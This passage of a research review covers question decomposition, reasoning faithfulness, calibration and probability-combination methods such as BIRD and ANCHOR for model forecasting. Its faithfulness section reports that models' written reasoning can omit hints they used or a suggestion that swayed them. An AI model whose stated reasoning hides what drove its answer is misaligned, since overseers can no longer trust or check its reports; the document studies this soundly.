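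An engineer who agreed with Wentworth explained why some knowledge can't be divided among people. On the engineer's projects, the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes to change an algorithm, which is hard to see unless one person understands both. Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought had raised a related difficulty in 2018. Someone who solves an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook uses concepts built up over many earlier exercises, and it isn't clear how a series of workers with 15 minutes each could solve it.

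Wentworth also doubts that isolation keeps bad answers from spreading. Workers may pass a persuasive answer up the tree even if it is wrong, and a very large tree produces many answers from which they may select the persuasive ones.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that copies of one AI model have less reason than employees to compete with each other, and that developers can work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy. Wentworth accepted the second point but thought people should test it with human workers first. Shah had also predicted before the relay that ten minutes would be too short, and would have been more optimistic about thirty. On that view, the relay's failure is little evidence against factored cognition with longer turns.

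The dispute is about whether factored cognition could make powerful AI systems safe. Wentworth argues that this would require the large majority of hard problems to be divisible, while agreeing that some are, as production lines show. A forecaster only needs the question at hand to be divisible. Parts of the Sentencing Bill question can clearly be answered separately, such as the gaps between stages. Other parts may not be separable. For example, the government's willingness to accept changes in the Lords may depend on how much time is left before the deadline.

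### Splitting with and without isolation

EleutherAI, a research collective, tested factored cognition on GPT-3 with arithmetic functions defined in terms of one another. Some prompts had the model work out which values it needed, and others had it combine them. The final answer was correct only if every step was. With one level of functions, splitting the problem this way raised accuracy to 22.0%, from 2.8% when the model answered directly. With three levels, it raised accuracy from zero to 0.9%.

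Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used ordinary questions instead in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They asked whether subquestions make a model's reasoning more faithful, meaning that the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. They compared three methods on a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3.

In chain-of-thought prompting, the model reasoned freely before answering. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it wrote subquestions and answered them one after another in a single text, with the original question in its context. In factored decomposition, it wrote a list of subquestions, and separate calls answered those that didn't depend on others. The model then inserted these answers into the remaining subquestions and repeated the process. A final call received the original question and all the subanswers.

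For instance, one question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. In one call, the model answered that The Shins formed in 1996, and in another, that Paramore formed in 2004. Nothing in either call indicated that the original question was about which band formed first.

The researchers used 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets. They tested faithfulness in four ways:

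1. They cut the reasoning short and asked for the answer. A model that gives the same answer without most of its reasoning probably wasn't relying on it.
2. They inserted a mistake into one step, had the model continue from there, and checked whether the final answer changed.
3. They added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer.
4. They rearranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct choice was always A, then tested questions where it was not.

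In the last two tests, the model's reasoning did not mention the suggestion or the pattern. A drop in accuracy therefore meant that something outside the written reasoning had affected the answer.

| | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning (higher is more faithful) | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
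| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | – | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy after a wrong suggestion, in points | −16.6 | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Change in accuracy when every example was A, in points | −7.1 | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

Writing subquestions in one text had almost no effect on accuracy, but answering them in isolation lowered accuracy by another 3.8 points. The effect depended on the questions. On OpenBookQA, which contains elementary science questions, factored decomposition scored 85.7%, compared with 88.0% for direct answers. On HotpotQA, where questions require several facts, it scored 83.0%, compared with 77.0% for direct answers.

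The benefit of isolation was clearest when the model was given a wrong suggestion. Answering subquestions with the suggestion in view gave no protection, and the model did worse than with free reasoning. Answering them in isolation reduced the loss to 9.2 points. Some loss may have remained because the model could still ignore subanswers that conflicted with the suggestion in the final call. The pattern of A answers had little effect on any of the three methods, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute the small gain for factored decomposition to noise.

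When a model's reasoning is more faithful, its final answer depends more on its subanswers, so a wrong subanswer is more likely to make the final answer wrong. An inserted mistake changed 33.6% of answers with factored decomposition but only 9.6% with chain of thought. Factored decomposition is therefore better for a reader who wants to check the reasoning, but chain of thought may be better for someone who only wants correct answers and expects some subanswers to be wrong.

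The model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense on their own, then repeated them without fixing them. A newer model would probably write better ones, but this may not be enough. In Madhwal and colleagues' experiment, answering subquestions in separate calls usually made the strongest models less accurate, even when the subquestions had been checked by hand.

### Whether written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer

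Later work broadly confirms that a model's written reasoning can be misleading. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that when reasoning models used hints, they mentioned them less than 20% of the time. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), models can also keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

How faithful the reasoning is depends on the model and the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, although the comparison tested only one kind of hint. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed single steps from the reasoning of 16 models to see whether the answer changed. Most general-purpose models nearly always gave the same answer, so their answers depended little on any single step. For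 OpenAI's o4-mini, removing a step changed the answer 74 to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions.

A plausible explanation is that models rely on written reasoning when they can't find the answer without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports earlier evidence for this. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) found that reasoning was more faithful in lower-resource languages, where a model presumably has less knowledge. The languages and tasks that produced faithful reasoning were only moderately consistent across the four models it tested, so the pattern can't reliably predict whether the reasoning behind any one answer is faithful.

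A list of subquestions about the Sentencing Bill may therefore have had no effect on the forecast that follows it. If the model already leans towards 20%, it can write subanswers that justify 20%. Isolation prevents this because the calls that write them contain no information about which forecast the subanswers would support. The final call can still ignore the subanswers. One test is to change a subanswer, for example from three committee days to ten, and see whether the forecast moves.

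### Questions that check a draft

Subquestions can also come after an answer. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) introduced chain-of-verification in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would expose mistakes in it, answers them, and revises the draft. When asked for politicians born in New York, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton. When then asked where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago, and it left her out of the revised list.

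Dhuliawala and colleagues tested whether the model should see its draft while answering the checking questions. In the joint version, one prompt produced both the questions and the answers, with the draft in view. In the two-step version, a second prompt contained all the questions but not the draft. In the factored version, every question had its own prompt. The model was Llama 65B, without access to search:

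| Method | People by profession and birthplace: correct share of names | Wikipedia categories: correct share of names | Biographies: factual accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 55.9 |
| Checked with the draft in view | 29% | 15% | 60.8 |
| Checked without the draft, all questions together | 36% | 21% | – |
| Checked without the draft, each question alone | 32% | 22% | 63.7 |
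| Each question alone, then an explicit comparison with the draft | – | – | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft helped on all three tasks, probably because a model with its earlier mistakes in context tends to repeat them. Separating the questions from each other had no consistent further benefit. The largest gain on biographies came from bringing the draft back after the model had answered the questions independently, and using another prompt to check it for contradictions with the answers. Having the draft in context evidently helps the model when it is comparing, but not when it is recalling facts.

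The wording of the questions mattered too. On the Wikipedia categories, with isolated answers, 22% of names were correct when the questions were open, such as "Where was this person born?", compared with 19% when they were yes-or-no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true. Such a question repeats the draft's claim, so it partly undoes the isolation.

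The method works because a model may know a fact but fail to use it when writing a list. Only about 17% of the names in the first task's drafts were correct, while the model answered about 70% of the checking questions correctly. In the two-step version, checking reduced the average number of wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also reduced the number of correct names from 0.59 to 0.38. Checking also can't supply knowledge the model lacks. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without outside data, a model may confirm its own mistakes.

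These results are about accuracy, since the model gave no probabilities. For forecasts, the closest equivalent would be for the model to draft a probability, answer questions about the facts behind it without seeing the number, and then revise it.

### What an isolated worker cannot know

Isolation also makes it harder to notice that a subquestion is the wrong one. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) gives an example from a system in which one model splits the question and a small model searches for each answer. The task was to identify the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. The right subquestions were who Hugh's father was and who the father's mother was. In the failed attempt, the subquestions were instead about Hugh's mother and her parents. The small model answered both correctly, but the final answer was wrong. A worker who knew the original question might have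 noticed the mistake. Using a larger model to split the questions improved the system much more than using one to search.

*PRoH* (2025) similarly traced the errors of a system that answers questions from a database of linked facts. Writing the final answer caused 43% of them, planning the subquestions caused 33%, and finding answers to the subquestions caused the fewest. Both systems had less difficulty answering subquestions than choosing them and combining the answers, the two steps that require seeing the whole question.

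The accuracy lost to isolation itself is harder to measure. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) points out that Radhakrishnan and colleagues changed both the number of calls and the information each call received. None of their methods used separate calls that also included the original question. *The Decomposition Tax* therefore varied only what one step passed to the next, controlled for text length, and found losses of up to 40 percentage points. The losses persisted in models from 2026.

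Smaller subquestions make each step easier but create more places to lose information. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) suggests that a model can reliably do only a limited amount of work in one context, and that splitting a task into pieces much smaller than that limit wastes computation on summaries and may disrupt the reasoning. The best size for a subquestion is still unknown.

When subquestions ask for probabilities, leaving out a condition can make the combined result wrong even if every worker answers correctly. In the chain for the Sentencing Bill, the last probability, 60% for agreement and Royal Assent in time, is conditional on both Houses having already passed the bill. If an isolated worker is asked only whether the Houses will agree and the bill will receive Royal Assent by 31 December, the correct answer is 20%, the same as for the whole chain, because the bill may fail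 at an earlier stage. The product is then 0.98 × 0.34 × 0.20, or 7%, which counts the risk of the earlier stages twice.

Answering subquestions in isolation doesn't guarantee independent errors. If the workers are copies of one model, they may all overestimate the chance that a bill passes, even without seeing each other's answers. Hiding the main question from them, as some forecasting systems do, removes only the errors that come from shared text.

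The missing condition is easier to fix, because a subquestion can include a fact without including anyone's forecast. The third worker could be asked to suppose that both Houses have passed the bill by 16 December but disagree about two amendments, and to estimate the chance of Royal Assent by the end of the year. That worker would have the condition the formula requires without knowing that someone else gave the whole bill a 35% chance.

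## Whether intermediate reasoning makes stated confidence more reliable

A subanswer can express doubt by giving a probability, such as 60%, but most are plain statements, such as "The Shins formed in 1996", which don't show whether the date was a guess. A final answer built on such statements may look more certain than it should. But working through intermediate steps can also bring up doubts and alternatives.

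In experiments on questions with known answers, reasoning models usually state more reliable confidence than similar models without reasoning training, but longer reasoning can make them more confident in wrong answers. Training a model on the quality of its stated confidence has improved reliability much more than prompting has.

### Reasoning models against ordinary ones

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six open reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary versions of the same models. Both kinds worked step by step, but the reasoning models also tried alternatives and backtracked. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets, two of trivia and four of academic multiple choice, and chose one of ten confidence ranges for each answer.

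Besides expected calibration error and the Brier score, they measured AUROC, which is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence levels, so it is closer to refinement than to calibration. The reasoning model did better on all three measures in 33 of 36 comparisons. Two of them were:

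| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5, ordinary | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.176 | 0.769 |
| TriviaQA | R1-Distill-Qwen, reasoning | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| NonambigQA | GLM-4, ordinary | 64.0% | 0.246 | 0.269 | 0.643 |
| NonambigQA | GLM-Z1, reasoning | 57.0% | 0.209 | 0.251 | 0.721 |

GLM-Z1 gave fewer correct answers than GLM-4 but had a better idea of which ones were correct, so the gain isn't just a side effect of higher accuracy. (The published figures for two other reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical in every column, so one set is probably a copying error.)

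To find the cause, Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning on TriviaQA and asked the model for its confidence again. Cutting the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence raised calibration error only from 0.042 to 0.063. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" raised it to 0.109. Removing the alternatives and second thoughts, which left a straight argument for the final answer, raised it the most, to 0.161. This error was slightly higher than with no reasoning (0.150), although the straight argument gave a better AUROC (0.734 against 0.689).

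A list of subquestions usually produces this kind of straight argument. The result suggests that some subquestions should be about rival answers (for instance, who else might have written the book), but Yoon and colleagues did not test this.

### More reasoning against less

Most of the evidence on the other side comes from varying how long a model reasons. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, a team at Princeton University ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions, moving from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy rose slightly and calibration error rose much more. If a model never learned a fact, reasoning for longer can't supply it but can produce more text in support of a guess.

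The team also looked at questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so calibration error equals the average stated confidence. It rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. However, selecting only wrong answers makes any increase in confidence look bad, even one that was justified over the whole set, so the SimpleQA result is stronger evidence.

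The improvement on GPQA may also mean less than it seems to. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence for every answer, and reasoning raises its accuracy from 60% to 70%. Its calibration error falls from 0.30 to 0.20, but its confidence still doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Of the four models the team tested, all except Claude came close to this pattern, since their calibration error on a question set depended almost entirely on their accuracy.

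*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested how well models judge experts' confidence in statements about climate and health. Larger reasoning budgets consistently worsened calibration. Reasoning models were right 48.7% of the time, compared with 89.3% for models that could search, though the searches may have found the experts' own assessments.

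Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose that more reasoning inflates a model's confidence because the model leans towards an answer early on, and everything it writes afterwards tends to fit that answer. Its stated confidence then reflects how consistent the reasoning is, whether or not the answer is right. This is plausible, but their experiment barely supports it. On 47 trick questions, the small Llama model's calibration error fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 throughout. Calibration error can't be smaller than that gap, so some of the figures must be wrong.

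Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found clearer signs of such an effect in models that answer questions about images. Reasoning usually made the models more accurate but made token probabilities worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In one case, a model answered 3 inches when the correct answer was 2, and the probability of its answer rose sharply as the reasoning converged on it. The model had in effect already written the answer in its reasoning, so the token probability of the final answer mainly measured agreement with that reasoning.

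Agreement among ten separate attempts remained a reliable measure of confidence. With subquestions, each attempt would have to repeat the whole process, including the subanswers, because repeating only the last step would reuse the same possibly wrong subanswers. Even then, all the attempts may share a mistake, as they did on the Fermi problems.

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the two teams made different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues compared models that reconsider their answers with models that mostly don't, while the Princeton team compared longer and shorter reasoning in models that already do. When Yoon and colleagues made their models keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait", calibration didn't reliably improve either. The content of the reasoning seems to matter more than its length.

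A further test by the Princeton team supports this. They gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it how likely the answer was to be correct. A neutral request slightly increased calibration error on average. When they told the copy to look for flaws, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, but Claude became more overconfident. The team's multi-step prompt, which asked for a confidence level at each step, made little difference.

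### How subanswers lose their doubt

Suppose a model is asked for the home country of the director whose film won Best Picture at the 1998 Academy Awards. It answers three subquestions, concluding that the film was *Titanic*, the director was James Cameron, and Cameron comes from Canada. Assume it is 80% sure of each subanswer, the errors are independent, and any error makes the final answer wrong. Its confidence in the final answer should then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. But the model's stated confidence is 90%, because the last step uses only the three subanswers, which together imply Canada and are written without their uncertainty.

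Correlated errors could not justify 90% confidence. If the three errors always occurred together, all the subanswers would be right 80% of the time, and if no two ever occurred together, 40% of the time. Confidence above 80% could be justified only if wrong subanswers sometimes led to the right country by luck, for instance if the model picked the wrong film but its director was also Canadian. If answers like this one are right 51% of the time, stating 90% confidence gives an average Brier score of 0.40, compared with 0.25 for stating 51%.

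Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, describe the same fault in AI agents, which pass search queries, documents and intermediate answers from one component to the next. A component may have chosen between two nearly equal options, but the next one receives only the choice. Across the language models they tested, attaching a signal of uncertainty to what was passed on reduced overconfidence in the next component.

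They also compared several ways of passing on the uncertainty, using a single model with 1.5 billion parameters and questions that need several facts. Information taken from the model's internal activity worked better than a numerical score or a description in words, but it is hard for a person to interpret and usually unavailable for commercial models. The ranking may not hold for larger models.

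*LProp* (2026) points out that a score omits the alternatives. If the director turns out not to fit, "*Titanic*, 80%" gives no other film to try in the next step. A subanswer such as "probably *Titanic*, possibly *L.A. Confidential*" does give one. It also keeps a rival answer under consideration, which is the kind of content that helped calibration most in Yoon and colleagues' experiment.

Doubt that a model expresses in its reasoning may not affect its stated confidence. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes models writing that it is hard to decide between two answers and then giving one of them with high confidence.

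### Combining the uncertainty of many steps

Another approach is to measure the uncertainty of each step and combine the results into one figure. *SAUP* (2024) does this for agents with a weighted root mean square, which squares the uncertainties, averages them and takes the square root. This gives a very uncertain step more influence than an ordinary average would. With equal weights, uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 give 0.41, whereas their ordinary average is 0.30.

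This figure can help rank answers by risk, but it isn't a probability of error. If each step has an uncertainty of 0.2, the figure is 0.2 for both three steps and thirty. If the steps are also independent and all necessary, the chance of at least one error is 49% with three steps and 99.9% with thirty. Multiplying the confidence levels avoids this problem but assumes independence, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that errors are correlated across an agent's steps because each step builds on earlier output.

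*PropUQ-MAS* (2026) models how risk spreads between agents that work on a problem together. Compared with measures that assess each agent separately, this approach improved the AUROC for detecting wrong intermediate outputs by 6.1% on average. A second measure, of how well the scores identify the outputs to discard first, improved by 47.6%. Each agent in that test wrote a complete solution, so the result may not carry over to subanswers that cover only part of the problem.

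Confidence early in a task may be unreliable. The main finding of *Last Step Matters* (2026) is that early uncertainty doesn't predict whether an agent will fail at a long task. In *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) found a related weakness using quiz questions that reveal their clues one at a time, from hard to easy. In matches against teams of trivia players, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave premature wrong answers much more often than the people did. Both models are now old, but the format is a good test of whether confidence matches the clues revealed so far.

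### Removing doubtful steps

One can delete claims until the rest meet a chosen standard of reliability, instead of calculating a confidence level. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses examples with known answers to set the cutoff for deletion. Earlier work applied it to each claim separately, which can delete a step of a calculation but keep a later step that depends on it.

Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, take these dependencies into account:

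1. A language model splits a solution into claims, and another records which claims depend on which.
2. The model solves the problem five more times. A claim that rarely appears in the other solutions gets a high risk score.
3. For any given risk limit, a program removes the claims above it, along with every claim that depends on a removed one.
4. On a set of practice problems, people check the claims, and the program finds how high the limit can go on each problem before an error gets through.
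5. The program sets a limit that would have kept the desired share of practice problems free of errors, and applies it to new problems.

If the new problem comes from the same source as the n practice problems, and α is the error rate one is willing to accept, then

P(the remaining claims are all correct and supported) ≥ 1 − α

With 49 practice problems and α = 0.1, for example, the limit has to work on 45 of the 49. If the model records the dependencies badly, the method deletes more than it needs to, but this lower bound still holds as long as people judge the remaining claims by whether they are correct and supported.

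On competition mathematics problems, the method left 90% of solutions free of errors while keeping close to 80% of the claims. A solution can be free of errors without answering the question, though, and at this 90% level only 64% of the error-free solutions still contained a correct final answer.

The filtered solutions were also useful starting points. GPT's original answers were wrong 28% of the time. When the researchers set α to 0.05 and asked the model to complete the filtered solutions, the error rate fell to 10%. It fell only to 26% when the solutions were filtered claim by claim. Removing a doubtful step along with everything built on it evidently makes it easier for the model to start again from what remains.

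The guarantee covers the average over many problems and doesn't give the probability that a particular answer is correct. GPT-4o also had trouble recording the dependencies in long solutions. The method works only with claims that people can mark as right or wrong, which excludes a subanswer such as "the Lords have a 34% chance of finishing in time".

### Whether models know their own ability

Most methods for carrying uncertainty from one step to the next assume that a model's confidence in a step reflects its own chance of getting that step right. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested this assumption with 20 models from seven developers and six sets of questions. They asked each model whether it could answer a question, then compared the models in pairs. If the assumption holds, a model that says it can answer a question should do better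 on it than a model that says it can't.

The correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance was only 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics. For models of similar accuracy, there was no correlation. The models mostly agreed on which questions looked hard, and one model's self-assessment predicted another model's performance about as well as that model's own.

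One set of mathematics problems seemed to be an exception, with a correlation of 0.072, but the reasoning models had often solved these problems before saying whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge. Confidence stated after solving a problem is still useful to someone who only needs a reliable estimate, which is a reason to ask for confidence in a subanswer after the model has tried the subquestion.

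Their experiment required yes-or-no answers and measured whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so it provides little evidence about calibration. But it suggests that the 80% for each step of the *Titanic* question may reflect only that questions of this kind are fairly easy for language models.

The models' reasoning contained information that their verdicts didn't reflect. Moran and Whiting trained a simple statistical program on features of the question and of the text in which a model judged its own ability. The text features included length and how often words like "maybe" and "wait" appeared. On legal questions the program had an AUROC of 0.788, while the model's own verdicts, averaged over 20 attempts, were no better than chance at 0.474. The program also did better than the model's verdicts on two other question sets.

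### Training for calibrated confidence

Ordinary training for reasoning models gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident guess costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier score from the reward. If the model states confidence q,

reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one

A wrong answer with 90% confidence now gets −0.81, and a wrong answer with 20% confidence gets −0.04. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the average reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence q equals p. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its confidence honestly.

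The log score would not work here, even though it is proper. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5, or −0.19, on average. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, so the model would learn to give wrong answers to hard questions.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from some of the questions. They also varied whether the prompt told the model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence:

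| Training reward | Analysis of uncertainty | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other question sets | Calibration error on those sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only | Yes | 62.3% | 0.34 | 52.6% | 0.39 |
| Correctness and Brier score | No | 61.7% | 0.09 | 56.5% | 0.26 |
| Correctness and Brier score | Yes | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

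A model that always claims to be certain would produce figures like those in the first row, where 63% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37 add up to 1. AUROC rose from 0.50 in that row to 0.69 with the new reward and the analysis, so the model had become more cautious and had also learned to recognize some of its wrong answers.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports a similar change, in which wrong answers that came with high confidence before training came with low confidence afterward. The researchers think the model already had the relevant information and learned through training to reflect it in its stated confidence, which would fit Moran and Whiting's finding about unused information.

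*CALIBER* (2026) adds that a model stating its confidence before reasoning is estimating whether it will be able to solve the problem, while a model stating it afterwards is estimating whether one particular answer is correct. The two estimates therefore need separate training targets.

Damani and colleagues did not test whether such training makes explicit subquestions unnecessary, but they did test a related intermediate step, in which the model analyzes its uncertainty. This analysis made little difference without the new reward. With the reward, it brought a further improvement but roughly doubled the amount of text. If subquestions behave similarly, they are a poor substitute for training but a useful addition to it. Unlike the analysis, they may also improve the answer itself by bringing in facts.

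The trained model was still far from reliable on unfamiliar questions, where its calibration error was 0.21. When it gave several answers to the same question, only one of which could be right, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

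## Combining subanswers with an explicit probability model

A language model's stated probabilities for rival answers can add up to more than 100%, which violates the rules of probability. Calculating them with a formula prevents this error, so some researchers have the model supply only factors and rough judgments, and leave the final calculation to a program. The resulting probabilities agree with people's rankings of evidence better than the probabilities models state directly, but the researchers did not check them against outcomes. The formula also counts the same fact several times if several factors restate it.

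### How BIRD turns factors into a probability

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, describe a method for choosing between two outcomes, such as whether or not a government should build a charging station at a particular site. It works as follows:

1. The model writes ten sentences for each outcome, describing situations that would make it more likely, and condenses them into factors with a few possible values each. One factor might be traffic, with the values heavy and light. The model also says which outcome each value supports, and the program drops factors that make no difference.
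2. The program draws 128 random combinations that give every factor a value. The model rates the outcome for each combination in words, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and the program converts its seven phrases into 0, 20, 40, 50, 60, 80 and 100%.
3. Each factor value gets one number, which stands for the probability of the outcome given that value alone. It starts at 75% if the value supports the outcome, 50% if it is neutral and 25% if it supports the other outcome. The program then adjusts the numbers until a formula reproduces the model's ratings as closely as possible.
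4. The model reads the actual case and decides which factor values it implies.
5. If the case doesn't mention a factor, the program treats all its values as equally likely and averages the formula's results over them.

The model chooses the factors and rates the combinations before it receives the details of the case, so it can't pick factors to justify an answer it already favors. It also never has to state a precise probability.

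If the numbers for the factor values are p₁ to pₙ, the formula is

P(outcome given all factors) = p₁p₂…pₙ ÷ [p₁p₂…pₙ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)]

The formula is simpler in odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability, because it multiplies the odds together. A probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. Three factors at 0.75 give 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, which is a probability of 0.96. If one of the three is unfavorable, at 0.25, the result is 0.75. If a case description includes two favorable factors and leaves the third unspecified, the program averages 0.96 and 0.75 and gets 0.86.

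Feng and colleagues took the formula from a 1982 paper by Robert Bordley, whose general version has two more settings:

odds of the outcome = prior odds × (odds given factor 1 ÷ prior odds)^w₁ × (odds given factor 2 ÷ prior odds)^w₂ × …

The prior odds are the odds before considering any factor, and each weight w sets how much its factor counts. BIRD sets the prior probability to 50% and each weight to 1.

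An even prior can be badly wrong for forecasts. Suppose 20% of bills in a similar position meet their deadline, and three unrelated facts about a bill each triple its odds. The bill's probability is then 87%. Any one of these facts alone would raise the probability from 20% to 43%. The formula with an even prior treats every number below 50% as evidence against the outcome, so it combines three estimates of 43% into 30%. BIRD's fitting step may partly correct this, because the numbers have to reproduce the model's ratings of whole combinations. A method that asks the model for each number directly has no such correction.

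### Counting one fact several times

With weights of 1, the formula assumes that the factors are independent given the outcome. If three factors at 0.75 restate a single fact, the right answer is 0.75, but the formula still gives 0.96. This error, called double counting, resembles the effect of correlated errors in a product, except that here each number may be correct on its own. Weights of one third would fix this example, but choosing them requires knowing how much the factors overlap.

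Double counting is a real risk when a model writes the factors. Qiu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, ran BIRD on the question of whether noodles cook more efficiently in hot or warm water. In one test case, hot water reduces the total time the noodles spend in the water. BIRD matched this to six factors: three about shorter cooking times, two about faster hydration and one about starch breaking down faster. With each factor at its starting value of 0.75, the formula would give a probability of 99.9%.

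Fitting can reduce the problem. If the model accounts for the overlap and rates the outcome "likely" (80%) when three duplicate factors are all present, the program will set each factor to about 61%, so that the three combine to 80%. But the method then depends on the model identifying all three in the actual case. If it identifies only one and treats the other two as unknown, the result is about 60%.

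### ANCHOR

Qiu and colleagues developed ANCHOR partly because BIRD's short lists of factors often don't fit the case. BIRD found no matching factor for about 12% of cases, including one about cooking noodles at high altitude, where water boils at a lower temperature. Feng and colleagues had left these unmatched cases out of their evaluation. A longer list covers more cases, but its factors overlap more.

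ANCHOR therefore generates about 80 factors for each commonsense scenario and groups them by meaning. The model names each group and removes redundant factors. For each case, a program finds the three closest groups and up to five factors in each, and the model votes on which of these factors the case supports.

ANCHOR then calculates the probability in two ways and averages the results. One calculation uses BIRD's formula, with a number for each factor that the model states directly. The other adds latent variables, which are hidden common causes that the model proposes, such as cooking efficiency. Factors with the same latent variable are evidence about that variable, and affect the outcome only through it. If the model gives each factor the number θ, the probability of seeing a group of factors under a given outcome is

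P(factors given outcome) = P(L given outcome) × θ₁θ₂… + P(not L given outcome) × (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂)…

where L means that the latent variable is present. Suppose L has a probability of 0.75 under one outcome and 0.25 under the other, and every factor has a θ of 0.75:

| Factors that share a latent variable | BIRD's formula | With the latent variable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 62.5% | 69% |
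| 3 | 96% | 73% | 85% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 75% | 87% |

The latent variable keeps the probability from rising above 75%, no matter how many times the factors repeat the same point, but it also gives a single factor too little weight. The model judged that this factor alone makes the outcome 75% likely, but ANCHOR applies the 75% to the link between the factor and the latent variable, then discounts again for the link between the latent variable and the outcome. Averaging also brings back some of the double counting, so three restatements of one fact give a probability of 85%.

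Qiu and colleagues tested the methods on Common2Sense, a set of commonsense questions. Each test item had two pieces of information that both supported the same outcome. People had judged which one supported it more strongly, or whether they were equal. The method gave each a separate probability, and the researchers checked whether the probabilities came out in the same order. The score, average F1, is roughly the share of pairs in the right order, and random guessing gets 0.333. With Qwen2.5-72B, the results were:

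| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| ANCHOR | 0.606 |
| Model sees both pieces and picks the stronger, without probabilities | 0.534 |
| BIRD, forced to match at least one factor | 0.526 |
| Model states a probability directly | 0.470 |
| Model reasons step by step, then states a probability | 0.311 |

Part of the formulas' advantage may be that they produce finer-grained numbers. People judged only about 10% of the pairs equal, so a model that tends to give round numbers loses points whenever it gives both pieces the same probability. In an example from Feng and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 twice gave the same probability to two charging sites that differed in quality.

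The advantage is much smaller when the task is only to choose the more likely outcome. In Feng and colleagues' experiments on Common2Sense, BIRD was right 92.3% of the time with Llama 3.1, compared with 90.8% for step-by-step reasoning. With Llama 2, BIRD did worse, at 89.0% compared with 93.8%.

When Qiu and colleagues added factors without grouping them, ANCHOR's F1 fell from 0.596 to 0.400, which is worse than asking the model directly. Double counting probably explains only part of the drop, because the groups also guide the search for relevant factors. Removing the guided search but keeping the groups lowered F1 to 0.491. Removing the latent variables lowered it to 0.506, but with the smaller Qwen2.5-32B, removing them lowered F1 by only 0.014, so how much they help seems to depend on the model.

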